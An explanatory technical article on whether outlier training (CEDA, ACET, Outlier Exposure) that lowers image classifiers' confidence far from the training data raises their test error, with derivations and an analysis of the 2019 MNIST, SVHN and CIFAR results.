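# Whether Lowering Confidence Far from the Training Data Raises the Test Error of Image Classifiers

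## What confidence is and how training lowers it

An image classifier assigns an image one class from a fixed list, such as the ten digits. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which compute their output through a long chain of additions, multiplications and simple nonlinear steps. Training adjusts the many numbers used in these steps, called weights, on images with known labels. The network gives a probability for every class on the list, and the largest of these, called its confidence, indicates how far to trust the answer. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should rely more on its other sensors when the camera network has low confidence about what is in the way.

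Networks often assign large probabilities to inputs that belong to none of their classes. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) trained a network on photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, then tested it on smoothed random noise. Its largest class probability averaged 0.825 on the noise, against 0.949 on real test images. Researchers can change the training to lower this number on noise and other strange inputs. How such training affects the network's mistakes on ordinary images is a separate question, and answering it requires distinguishing several quantities that are easy to confuse.

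### Logits, softmax and test error

For each image, a network with K classes computes K real numbers, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the largest logit, which also has the largest probability. Confidence is that probability. With K classes, it can't fall below 1/K, its value when all classes are equally probable (a uniform prediction).

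Test error is the share of held-out images from the training distribution that the network labels wrongly. Such images are in-distribution. Noise, or photographs of things outside the list of classes, are out-of-distribution (OOD). Test error depends only on which logit is largest and takes no account of the margin, and this is why lower confidence need not mean more mistakes. Take a network with three classes and an image of a cat:

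| Logits (cat, dog, horse) | Probabilities | Confidence | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0 | 0.936, 0.047, 0.017 | 0.936 | cat |
| 1, 0.25, 0 | 0.543, 0.257, 0.200 | 0.543 | cat |
| 1, 1.25, 0 | 0.377, 0.484, 0.139 | 0.484 | dog |

In the second row, every logit is a quarter of its old value. Confidence drops by about 0.4, and the answer is still right. In the third row, confidence drops a little further, but the dog logit is now larger than the cat logit, so the network makes a mistake. The definition of confidence therefore doesn't determine whether test error rises when confidence falls.

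The step from the first row to the second is called temperature scaling, which divides all logits by the same positive number T. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that raising T always raises the uncertainty of a classifier's output, and that temperature scaling is the only linear transformation of the logits that never changes the predicted class. A training method that changes the weights can change the predicted class.

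In ordinary training too, confidence and error don't always improve together. Guo and colleagues followed a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, its probabilities on test images got worse by the usual measure of fit, while its test error fell from 29% to 27%. They also varied weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Increasing it kept bringing confidence closer to the true rate of correct answers, well past the amount that gave the best accuracy. Neither result involves OOD inputs, and both date from 2017, but they are reason enough to measure test error by counting mistakes rather than infer it from confidence.

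### The four datasets

Most of that counting uses four public collections of small images.

- MNIST, from LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *THE MNIST DATABASE*, holds handwritten digits in shades of grey, 28 by 28 pixels each, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.
- SVHN, which Netzer, Wang and colleagues, in *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*, introduced in 2011, holds colour digits that they cropped from photographs of house numbers, with 73,257 for training, 26,032 for testing and 531,131 easier extras.
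- CIFAR-10, from Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, holds colour photographs in ten classes such as frog and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.
- CIFAR-100 has the same format and the same totals but 100 classes, which leaves only 500 training images and 100 test images for each.

Test set size matters when differences in error are small. One mistake changes the test error by 0.01 percentage points on a test set of 10,000 images, and by about 0.004 on SVHN. A network with 0.5% test error on MNIST gets 50 images wrong, so ten more mistakes would raise its error by a fifth, or 0.1 percentage points. SVHN is much harder than MNIST; Netzer and colleagues put human accuracy on its test images at 98.0%.

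### Why confidence grows far from the data

Hein and colleagues gave a mathematical reason for the high confidence. Their theorem applies to networks that use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the space of all inputs into finitely many flat-sided convex regions. Inside each region, every logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. Convolutional layers, residual connections and the common kinds of pooling do not change this.

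Let V be the matrix of weights in a region, with one row per class. The theorem assumes that no region's V has two identical rows, which Hein and colleagues think is almost always true of a normally trained network. Then for every input x outside a set of zero volume, there is a class whose probability at the point αx tends to 1 as the factor α grows without limit. This means that in almost every direction from the origin, the network becomes as close to certain as you like at points far enough away.

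The proof relies on each linear region being convex, meaning that it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. A straight ray that leaves a region therefore cannot return to it, and since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually stays in one. There, each logit has the form $\alpha\langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$, where $v_k$ is the row of V for class k and $a_k$ is a constant. Each logit is thus a straight line in α. Unless two lines tie for the largest slope, which happens only in the exceptional directions, one line's lead over every other grows linearly with α. Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so the probability of the leading class goes to 1.

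A two-class network with a single input x shows how quickly this happens. Suppose that in the last region the logits are 2x and x. The gap between them is x, and the confidence is $1/(1+e^{-x})$, which rises from 0.993 at x = 5 to 0.99995 at x = 10 because the gap keeps growing. There may be no training data near either point, and nothing about x = 10 justifies more certainty than x = 5.

Temperature scaling does not prevent high confidence far from the training data. With T = 10, the gap shrinks to x/10, and the network reaches a confidence of 0.993 at x = 50 instead of x = 5. Confidence still approaches 1 as x grows, for every fixed T. Rejecting low-confidence inputs does not help either, because these inputs have high confidence.

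As Hein and colleagues point out, α can't grow without limit for images, because pixel values are bounded, usually between 0 and 1 after rescaling. Multiplying an image by a large enough factor produces something that is no longer an image. If x in the example above could not exceed 1, confidence would stop at 0.73. But with logits 20x and 10x, it would already be 0.99995 at x = 1. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how confident a network is on noise images or unrelated photographs within the pixel limits, so that has to be measured.

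Starting from images of uniform random noise, they looked for the smallest scaling factor that brought a normally trained network to 99.9% confidence. Over 10,000 trials, the median factor was 1.5 for MNIST, 28.1 for SVHN, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 9.9 for CIFAR-100. They then projected the scaled inputs back into the permitted pixel range, and on every dataset at least 98.7% of them still got more than 95% confidence. So this high confidence also occurs within the range of valid images, even though the theorem does not guarantee it there.

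### A network without the problem

The same paper has a second theorem, about an older design. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, each logit is a sum of bumps centred on the training points $x_l$:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l} \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}$$

Far from all training points every bump is close to zero. So all logits are nearly equal and the prediction is nearly uniform. Hein and colleagues give the distance at which this sets in. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training point, and let α (now a measure of the bump heights, not the scaling factor from before) be the largest total difference between the coefficients of two classes. Every class probability lies within ε of 1/K whenever

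$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma} \log\left(\frac{\alpha}{\log(1+K\varepsilon)}\right)$$

With K = 10, ε = 0.01, α = 100 and γ = 0.1, the inner logarithm is log 1.1 ≈ 0.0953. The ratio is about 1,049, its logarithm is about 6.96, and r² must be at least 69.6. That makes r about 8.3, and beyond this distance every class gets a probability between 0.09 and 0.11. An all-zero and an all-one image of MNIST's size are 28 apart, so valid images can be more than 8.3 apart. The parameter values are only illustrative, and the theorem implies nothing about how well an RBF network classifies.

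Certainty far from the data comes from the form of the function, and classifiers need not have it. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, warn that the ReLU theorem does not automatically apply to smooth alternatives such as GELU, although the outputs of a GELU network they measured also diverged far from the data. Changes to the architecture can remove the effect: *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding an extra class does so, and Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove that a single normalisation layer keeps outputs bounded, though their proof is for infinitely wide networks that predict a number rather than a class.

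### The loss that pushes confidence down

The more common approach keeps the architecture and changes what the training procedure minimises. Normal training, or plain training, minimises cross-entropy on the labelled images: the average of $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Outlier training adds a second term,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i) \; + \; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[L_{\text{out}}(z)\right],$$

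where z is an outlier, that is, an OOD input used during training, and $L_{\text{out}}$ is large when the network is confident on z. The factor λ, the outlier weight, sets how much the second term counts. At λ = 0 plain training is left.

Hein and colleagues take $L_{\text{out}}$ to be the logarithm of the confidence. With ten classes, it ranges from 0 at full certainty to −2.3 at the uniform prediction. Another choice is the cross-entropy between the network's output and a uniform target, $-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k$. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) lists Outlier Exposure (OE), which trains the network towards this uniform target with a large auxiliary set of real images.

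Both choices are smallest at the uniform prediction, but their gradients differ. The derivative with respect to the top logit is 1 − p for the first and p − 1/K for the second, where p is the confidence. For an outlier with the probabilities in the first row of the cat table, these are 0.064 and 0.603, so the gradient from the uniform target is almost ten times as large. At a confidence of 0.4 the order reverses, with 0.6 for the first and 0.07 for the second. The same value of λ therefore doesn't lower confidence equally strongly in two papers that make different choices.

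The outlier term does not use the labels of real images. It can reorder the logits of a test image only because both terms act on the same weights. How much it reorders them should depend on what the outliers look like, which varies a lot between methods. Hein and colleagues use noise in two versions of their method. The plain version is CEDA (confidence enhancing data augmentation). The second, ACET (adversarial confidence enhancing training), searches near each noise image for the point with the highest confidence and penalises that point. Both versions changed test error by less than one percentage point on all four datasets.

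ACET also changed the results of the scaling experiment, though the effect varied by dataset. The median factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose to about 3 × 10¹⁵ on MNIST, 49.8 on SVHN and 45.3 on CIFAR-10, but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. After projection back into the pixel range, the share of inputs above 95% confidence fell to zero on MNIST and CIFAR-100 and to 3.4% on CIFAR-10, but was still 50.2% on SVHN. The theorem still applies because these are still ReLU networks, but except on SVHN, ACET mostly confined high confidence in this experiment to inputs outside the pixel range.

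### Three meanings of generalisation

Hein and colleagues conclude that better confidence far from the data "does not impair the generalization performance", by which they mean test error. Other authors use "generalization" or similar words for two other measures, and a result on one of the three may not hold for the others.

Tests of OOD detection measure how well confidence separates familiar images from strange ones. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that a random in-distribution input has higher confidence than a random OOD input, with 0.5 for chance. Suppose two digits get confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and two noise images get 0.8 and 0.5. The digit has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. If outlier training lowers the 0.8 to 0.55, the AUROC becomes 1. The predicted labels of the digits haven't changed, so neither has the test error.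 Salehi and colleagues define the task so that a good system must both classify the known classes accurately and detect the rest.

Accuracy under covariate shift is the share of images a network classifies correctly when their look has changed, for instance through blur or a new drawing style, but their correct labels have not. Networks tend to do worse on such images however they were trained. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison from 2019 in which accuracy and the reliability of confidence both declined under shift. Lower confidence can be quite reasonable on these images, because a badly blurred 7 is harder to classify than a clean one. But the correct label is still 7, and accuracy counts only whether the network gives it.

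## What mathematics predicts about the cost

The easiest case to analyse is a classifier that has unlimited training data and can represent any function. Its output at one input does not constrain its output at another, so one can minimise the training loss separately at every input.

### The ideal classifier under a uniform target

Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ be the densities of real images and of outliers at an input x, and let $q_k$ be the probability that a real image at x belongs to class k. Most images have one class with $q_k$ close to 1, but some are ambiguous: a scrawl that is a 4 in six cases out of ten and a 9 in the other four has q = 0.6 and 0.4. If the classifier's output at x is $f_1, \dots, f_K$, the contribution of x to the loss of outlier training is

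$$p_{\text{in}}(x)\sum_k -q_k \log f_k \;+\; \lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x) \sum_k -\tfrac{1}{K}\log f_k .$$

Divide by $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and write $w = \lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$. The two sums merge into one:

$$\sum_k -\left(q_k + \frac{w}{K}\right)\log f_k .$$

This is a cross-entropy whose weights add up to 1 + w. A cross-entropy is smallest when the output is proportional to the weights, so the ideal output is

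$$f_k = \frac{q_k + w/K}{1 + w}.$$

Lowering confidence on outliers adds w/K to every class's probability and divides the sum by 1 + w. The gap between two classes shrinks from $q_a - q_b$ to $(q_a - q_b)/(1+w)$, but for any finite w it keeps its sign and doesn't reach zero, so the predicted class is the same as under plain training. This holds for every outlier weight λ, even where outliers and real images overlap. Where there are no real images, w is infinite and the output is uniform, but no test image comes from there. With unlimited data and capacity, lowering confidence on outliers therefore doesn't raise test error.

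Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derive the same formula differently, by minimising the loss with Lagrange multipliers. They obtain $p(i|x)\,q_k + (1 - p(i|x))/K$, where p(i|x) is the probability that an input at x is real, in a mixture with λ outliers for every real image. Substituting p(i|x) = 1/(1 + w) gives the expression above. They use the result to study detection, where it reveals a drawback. For example, a classifier might be trained to name the country that issued a one-euro coin, with poker chips as outliers. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so the ideal output for a photo of that side is uniform, as it is for a poker chip, and confidence can't be used to distinguish the two. The test error doesn't rise, because nobody could name the country from the common side anyway.

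Bitterwolf and colleagues add that their results are asymptotic, that convergence to the ideal classifier can be infinitely slow, and that training methods have their own biases.

### When the penalty falls on the largest probability

The argument depends on the uniform target. Hein and colleagues describe their training as enforcing a uniform distribution over the labels for noise inputs, but the outlier term in their paper, the logarithm of the confidence, gives a different ideal classifier.

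With two classes, let q be the probability of the likelier one and f the output for it. As long as f is at least 1/2, the loss at x is

$$-q\log f - (1-q)\log(1-f) + w\log f .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $(q-w)(1-f) = (1-q)f$, and so

$$f = \frac{q-w}{1-w}.$$

This is above 1/2 only while w is below 2q − 1. For larger w, the loss rises as f moves away from 1/2 in either direction, and the ideal output is a tie. For the ambiguous scrawl, with q = 0.6, the two losses compare as follows:

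| w | Uniform target | Largest log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 0.1 | 0.591 | 0.556 |
| 0.2 | 0.583 | 0.500 (tie) |
| 0.5 | 0.567 | 0.500 (tie) |

For the ambiguous image at w = 0.5, the uniform target still leaves the right class ahead, at 0.567, while the printed loss no longer favors either class. For an unambiguous image (q = 1), the printed loss leaves confidence at 1 until w reaches 1, whereas the uniform target has already lowered it to 0.76 at w = 0.9. The risk from the printed loss therefore falls entirely on ambiguous images. The printed loss can't reverse the order of two classes, because its outlier term has the same value whichever class has the higher probability, and reversing the order would only worsen the fit to the real labels.

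How much error could these ties cause? Suppose the classifier breaks every tie the wrong way. Each tied input then adds 2q − 1 to the error there. Ties occur only where 2q − 1 is at most w, and 2q − 1 is never more than 1, so the total increase is at most

$$\int \min\bigl(p_{\text{in}}(x),\, \lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x)\bigr)\,dx .$$

At λ = 1, the value Hein and colleagues used, this integral measures how much the two distributions overlap. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have no inputs in common.

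The overlap between noise and real images is practically zero. Most of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit are black. If each pixel of a noise image takes a random value between 0 and 1, the chance that 500 particular pixels all come out below 0.1 is $10^{-500}$. ACET's search can change every pixel by up to 0.3, which raises the chance of reaching such an image to about $10^{-199}$. Hein and colleagues also assume that the overlap is zero or close to zero, though these exact figures don't apply to their noise because they smooth it. They note that the search could land on a real image if the noise and image distributions did overlap.

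A large collection of web photographs may well contain the classes the network is learning. In the ideal case, the uniform target is still harmless on such photographs, but the printed loss can raise test error even with unlimited data.

### What the ideal case leaves out

Real networks have limited data and capacity, and they learn in small steps until a chosen stopping point. Any of these can cause a target that is harmless in theory to increase or decrease the number of mistakes.

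When training data is limited, adding even correctly labelled points can raise the test error. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, prove this for linear regression without noise, in which the learner takes the smallest coefficients that fit its data exactly. Suppose the true coefficients of three inputs are 1, 0 and some number c, and the only training point is (0, 0, 1). The learner gets (0, 0, c). Now add the point (1, 1, 0) with its correct value, 1. The smallest coefficients that fit both points are (½, ½, c), so the first coefficient is closer to its true value and the second is further away. If the first input has variance 1 and the second has variance 9, the mean squared test error rises from 1 to 2.5. If both have variance 1, it falls to 0.5. The general theorem also shows a benefit in the directions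 that the new points determine and a possible harm in the others. The harm can't exceed the benefit if the inputs vary equally in all directions, or if the old and new points together span the whole space.

Outlier training isn't regression, so the theorem applies to it only by analogy. In both cases, though, an ideal solution satisfies the old and new requirements together, and the harm comes from having too little data to find it. This mechanism predicts that the gap in test error between outlier training and plain training shrinks as the number of labelled images grows. Raghunathan and colleagues saw such a shrinking gap on CIFAR-10 for adversarial training, which trains on slightly altered images that keep their labels.

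Outliers can also help when training data is limited. Suppose a two-class linear classifier has logit gap $v \cdot x$ and the outliers are noise whose pixels are independent, with mean zero and variance σ². For small gaps g, the loss under the uniform target is approximately log 2 + g²/8, and its average over the noise is log 2 + σ²‖v‖²/8, which is a constant plus a weight decay penalty. Noise outliers should therefore lower test error where plain training overfits and do little where weight decay is already strong. Hein and colleagues used weight decay for all their networks, including the plain ones, so this benefit may be small in their comparison. Researchers have deliberately sought this kind of benefit by training with a "Universum", a set of examples that belong to none of the classes.

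Limited capacity is the clearest source of a lasting rise in test error. *BootOOD* (2025), which proposes synthetic outliers instead of collected ones, warns that making room for many kinds of outliers in the main classifier can lower its accuracy. In a small example of how this can happen, the labels are +1 and −1, and each image has two features that are also +1 or −1. The first feature matches the label in 95% of images and the second in 90%, and the two are independent given the label. The classifier's logit gap is $a x_1 + b x_2$, so its answer follows the feature with the larger weight. Plain training on unlimited data gives a = 2.94 and b = 2.20, so the classifier follows the first feature and has a test error of 5%.

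The training set now also includes outliers whose first feature is +1 or −1 equally often and whose second is 0. The uniform target lowers a but doesn't directly affect b. Once λ passes about 0.15, a is smaller than b, so the classifier follows the less accurate feature and test error doubles to 10%. No outlier coincides with a real image, and more data wouldn't help. The error rises because the formula can't ignore the first feature when the second is 0 and still use it otherwise. A network that can do this gives the outliers a gap of zero and keeps its 5% error. If limited capacity is the cause, the increase in test error should persist with more training images and shrink with larger networks. Errors on the training images should also rise, which limited data alone need not cause.

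In the same example, outliers could instead lower test error if the second feature had matched the labels in a small training set only by chance, because outliers that contained it would reduce its weight. Learning to recognise outliers may also improve the network's internal features for classifying images, since it uses the same features for both tasks. Bitterwolf and colleagues favour this explanation for the small accuracy gains of some methods they compared. To test it, one could freeze everything except the last layer after outlier training, retrain that layer on labelled images alone, and do the same with a network trained without outliers. Any remaining difference in test error would have to come from the features. Changing what the outliers depict, while keeping λ and their number fixed, should also change the result.

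The gradients of the two loss terms can conflict, so that a training step that lowers the outlier term raises the classification term. This predicts slower learning, and higher test error if training ends before the network has caught up. But opposed gradients late in training are not enough to show that the outlier term reduces accuracy. When the gradient of the full loss is zero, the gradient of the classification term must equal −λ times the gradient of the outlier term. The two gradients are then either both zero or exactly opposed, however well the network classifies. Experimenters would also need to show that the classification loss stays higher than under plain training after the same number of steps, and that test error is higher too.

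Early stopping could shift the comparison in either direction. If the outlier term slows training, a fixed number of passes through the data may leave the network short of its best accuracy. But if plain training has begun to overfit by then, the slower network will have the lower test error. Tracking test error during training would reveal both effects. Choosing each method's stopping point on held-out validation images would also reveal them, because a difference caused only by timing should then disappear.

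### Theorems about a trade-off

Several papers prove bounds that seem relevant to test error, but the bounds are on other quantities. The most direct claim of a trade-off relies on an assumption that flexible networks are unlikely to satisfy.

*Generalized Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves an upper bound on a joint error, which measures how far the network's output is from the true label on real images and from the uniform distribution on outliers. An upper bound can't show that lowering confidence on outliers raises the test error. The joint error can also fall while its classification part rises, if the output on outliers improves enough to offset the rise.

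Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *AOE* that training towards the uniform target shrinks the differences between logits on outliers. They also derive an upper bound on the separation between real images and outliers, meaning the difference between their average confidence scores. Some shrinking raises this bound, but too much lowers it, and they conclude that uniform labels are suboptimal for detecting outliers. Reducing this upper bound doesn't prove that a network achieves less separation, and the bound doesn't depend on whether the network classifies real images correctly.

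Wan and colleagues replace the uniform target with a softened version of the network's own prediction, so that a school bus may remain closer to "truck" than to "cat". For classification, this gives up the guarantee derived above. With a fixed target $t_k$ in place of 1/K, the ideal output becomes $(q_k + w t_k)/(1+w)$, and a target that favors some classes can reverse their order where outliers and real images overlap. For the ambiguous scrawl, with w = 0.5, a target of 0.25 for the right class and 0.75 for the other gives the right class 0.483 and the wrong one 0.517, so the answer is now wrong. The softened predictions are less risky than this fixed target because softening preserves the network's current order of classes. Still, only a target that treats all classes equally removes the risk for every q.

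A direct claim of conflict comes from Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*. They give a lower bound on the cross-entropy of images under covariate shift, such as noisy photographs of the known classes:

$$\text{cross-entropy} \;\ge\; C - \mathbb{E}\sqrt{2\,(L_{\text{out}} - \log K)} - 2d .$$

Here $L_{\text{out}}$ is the cross-entropy between the output on test outliers and the uniform target. Its minimum is $\log K$, so the middle term is zero when the output on outliers is uniform. As that term shrinks, the lower bound rises, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that detecting outliers conflicts with classifying shifted images.

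The strength of the conflict depends on d. For any two functions that the network could represent, the average difference between their outputs can be measured on shifted images and on outliers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The value of d is the largest amount by which the first average can exceed the second, across all such pairs. When every image has one certain label, the constant C from the proof is at most 1 − 2/K, where K is the number of classes. For ten classes this limit is 0.8, so once d reaches 0.4, the right-hand side is zero or negative, and the theorem gives no information because cross-entropy is never negative.

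Zhang and colleagues argue that d is limited for image networks because outliers are so varied that some closely resemble images of the known classes. But d involves averages over all outliers, so a few lookalikes may not be enough to keep it below 0.4. Suppose a network can represent two functions that give opposite, fully certain answers on the shifted images and the outliers that resemble them, but agree on all other outliers. Then d is at least one minus the share of lookalikes, so it can be below 0.4 only if more than 60% of the outliers are lookalikes. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that deep networks can fit even randomly labelled images perfectly, which suggests that they are flexible enough to represent such a pair. When the outliers are noise, hardly any are lookalikes, so d would be well above 0.4.

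Even a small d wouldn't tell us whether test error rises, because cross-entropy and test error are different measures. A ten-class network that always gives the correct class a probability of 0.11 and the others about 0.099 each has a cross-entropy of 2.21, far higher than the theorem requires, yet it classifies every image correctly.

The proof doesn't depend on the images being shifted, so the inequality also applies to ordinary test images. If a ten-class network has a cross-entropy of 0.2 on them and gives a uniform output on outliers, and C is 0.8, then d must be at least 0.3. A network can therefore do well on both tasks without contradicting the theorem, as long as d isn't small. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, training with a uniform target on photographs lowered accuracy on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images only from 96.11% to 96.04%.

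## The 2019 noise-image experiment on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR

Hein and colleagues posted a first draft of their paper in December 2018 and presented the finished version at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2019. On each dataset they trained the same kind of network in three ways: plain training, CEDA and ACET. The draft covers MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. For the 2019 paper they added CIFAR-100, changed several settings and trained the networks again. The second round of training is useful because each version gives only one test error per method and dataset.

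The 2019 paper used LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST. On the other datasets it used a ResNet, a deeper network with shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it. Training lasted 100 epochs, or passes through the training images. All the networks had weight decay; without it, plain training would have been a weak baseline. For CEDA and ACET, λ was 1, so noise made up half of each batch, the group of images used for one update of the weights. The draft's recipe adds the noise to a full batch of real images, so it doesn't reduce the number of labelled images the network sees in an epoch.

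### The noise images

Half of the noise images start as real training images with their pixels shuffled. A shuffled MNIST digit still has many black pixels and a few white ones, but the pen strokes are gone. The other half start as pixels drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Both kinds then go through a Gaussian blur, which averages each pixel with its neighbours and turns fine grain into soft blobs. Blurring also pulls the pixel values closer together, so a last step stretches the contrast.

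The draft gives the exact settings of its version. The width σ of the blur is a random number between 0.25 and 1.25, chosen anew for each batch, so that the network sees both fine and coarse patterns. The contrast step replaces a pixel value v by

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma(v-0.5)}},$$

with γ chosen at random between 5 and 30. A pixel of 0.6 becomes 0.62 at γ = 5 and 0.95 at γ = 30. Some batches therefore look grey and others almost black and white.

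### The search inside ACET

CEDA trains on these images as they are. Hein and colleagues feared that it might take too many of them to lower confidence everywhere. Random samples leave nearly all of the space of possible images unvisited. ACET looks near each noise image for a place where the network is still confident. In the 2019 paper the search works like this, at every update of the weights:

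1. Start at the noise image z and compute the outlier loss with the current weights.
2. Compute how the loss changes with each pixel, and move every pixel by 0.0075 in the direction that raises it.
3. If a pixel is now more than 0.3 away from its value in z, move it back to that limit. If it has left the range from 0 to 1, move it back to the edge of the range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been 40 moves, then train on the worst point found instead of on z.

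Forty moves of 0.0075 add up to 0.3, so a pixel that always moves in the same direction reaches the limit on the last move. A pixel that starts at 0.5 can end anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8. The outlier loss in the 2019 paper is the logarithm of the confidence, so the worst point is the one that the network classifies most confidently among those the search found, though the search may have missed more confident points nearby.

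In the draft, the outlier loss was the cross-entropy with a uniform target, the search took 20 steps, and its radius on colour images was only 0.1. The draft shows examples of noise before and after the search, and Hein and colleagues found no structure in the altered images that resembled digits or CIFAR-10 objects. This matters for test error because if the search produced a readable 7, training on that image would teach the network to be unsure about 7s.

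The search adds a lot of computation. If one pass through a batch of real images, including the gradient computation, is one unit of work, plain training needs one unit per update and CEDA needs two. ACET needs about 42, because each of the search's 40 moves requires another pass through the noise half of the batch.

### How far confidence fell

An unchanged test error is informative only if the training also lowered confidence on inputs far from the training data. The draft reports the average confidences below. "Adversarial noise" is noise modified by a 40-step search for inputs that give the trained network high confidence. EMNIST contains handwritten letters, Fashion-MNIST contains greyscale pictures of clothing, and LSUN here means photographs of classrooms.

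| Trained on | Tested on | Plain | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | MNIST test images | 0.990 | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| | Noise | 0.609 | 0.116 | 0.100 |
| | Adversarial noise | 0.999 | 0.811 | 0.104 |
| | Grey CIFAR-10 | 0.496 | 0.138 | 0.100 |
| | Fashion-MNIST | 0.655 | 0.517 | 0.211 |
| | EMNIST | 0.821 | 0.790 | 0.751 |
| SVHN | SVHN test images | 0.980 | 0.978 | 0.980 |
| | Noise | 0.648 | 0.145 | 0.124 |
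| | Adversarial noise | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.229 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 0.698 | 0.484 | 0.570 |
| | LSUN | 0.686 | 0.293 | 0.411 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.949 |
| | Noise | 0.791 | 0.277 | misprint |
| | Adversarial noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.321 |
| | SVHN | 0.755 | 0.685 | 0.737 |
| | LSUN | 0.709 | 0.729 | 0.725 |

(For ACET on CIFAR-10 noise the draft has 0.015, which is below the minimum of 0.1 for ten classes.)

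Both methods greatly lowered confidence on ordinary noise, and neither changed it by more than 0.006 on real test images. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of lowering confidence far from the training data. On adversarial noise, CEDA left the SVHN and CIFAR-10 networks' confidence near 1, while ACET lowered it to 0.229 and 0.321 respectively.

Results on other real images were mixed. The MNIST network became much less confident on clothing but only slightly less confident on letters, and the CIFAR-10 network became a little more confident on classrooms. Hein and colleagues remark that confidence is harder to lower on images whose structure resembles that of the training images. Some confidence on letters is appropriate, because a handwritten "o" can look exactly like a zero.

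One result differs greatly between the draft and the 2019 paper. Hein and colleagues also used the same kind of search to alter real MNIST test images, and in the draft the plain network's confidence on these images was 0.997. ACET lowered this to 0.256, which they called partly unexpected because ACET never trains on altered digits. In the 2019 paper, the ACET figure is 0.854. Training would be most likely to raise test error if it lowered confidence close to real digits, and ACET did this much less in the 2019 paper than in the draft.

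### The test errors

The 2019 paper reports these test errors. The number of mistakes, in brackets, follows from the size of each test set.

| Dataset | Test images | Plain | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 0.51% (51) | 0.74% (74) | 0.66% (66) |
| SVHN | 26,032 | 3.53% (919) | 3.50% (911) | 3.52% (916) |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 8.87% (887) | 8.87% (887) | 8.44% (844) |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 31.97% (3,197) | 32.74% (3,274) | 32.24% (3,224) |

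Hein and colleagues cite "almost no difference" between the three methods as evidence that generalisation is unimpaired. The claim in the draft's introduction is more cautious: "similar or marginally worse generalization performance".

The largest difference in test error from plain training is 0.77 percentage points, for CEDA on CIFAR-100. On MNIST, CEDA's increase is only 0.23 points but is large in relative terms. CEDA made 23 more mistakes than plain training, an increase of 45%, and ACET made 15 more, an increase of 29%. On SVHN, both methods made slightly fewer mistakes than plain training. On CIFAR-10, CEDA made the same number as plain training, and ACET made 43 fewer.

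Could the MNIST increase be chance? A rough check treats each network's mistakes as if they came from a separate random sample of test images. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the two numbers of mistakes and $e_1$ and $e_2$ the two error rates. The difference divided by its standard error is

$$z = \frac{m_2 - m_1}{\sqrt{m_1(1-e_1) + m_2(1-e_2)}}.$$

For CEDA on MNIST this is 23/√(50.7 + 73.5), or about 2.1. If two networks were equally accurate, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about one time in twenty. The same calculation gives a 95% range for the change in test error:

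| Comparison with plain training | Change in mistakes | z | 95% range for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CEDA | +23 | 2.1 | 0.01 to 0.45 |
| MNIST, ACET | +15 | 1.4 | −0.06 to 0.36 |
| SVHN, CEDA | −8 | −0.2 | −0.35 to 0.29 |
| SVHN, ACET | −3 | −0.1 | −0.33 to 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10, CEDA | 0 | 0.0 | −0.79 to 0.79 |
| CIFAR-10, ACET | −43 | −1.1 | −1.21 to 0.35 |
| CIFAR-100, CEDA | +77 | 1.2 | −0.53 to 2.07 |
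| CIFAR-100, ACET | +27 | 0.4 | −1.02 to 1.56 |

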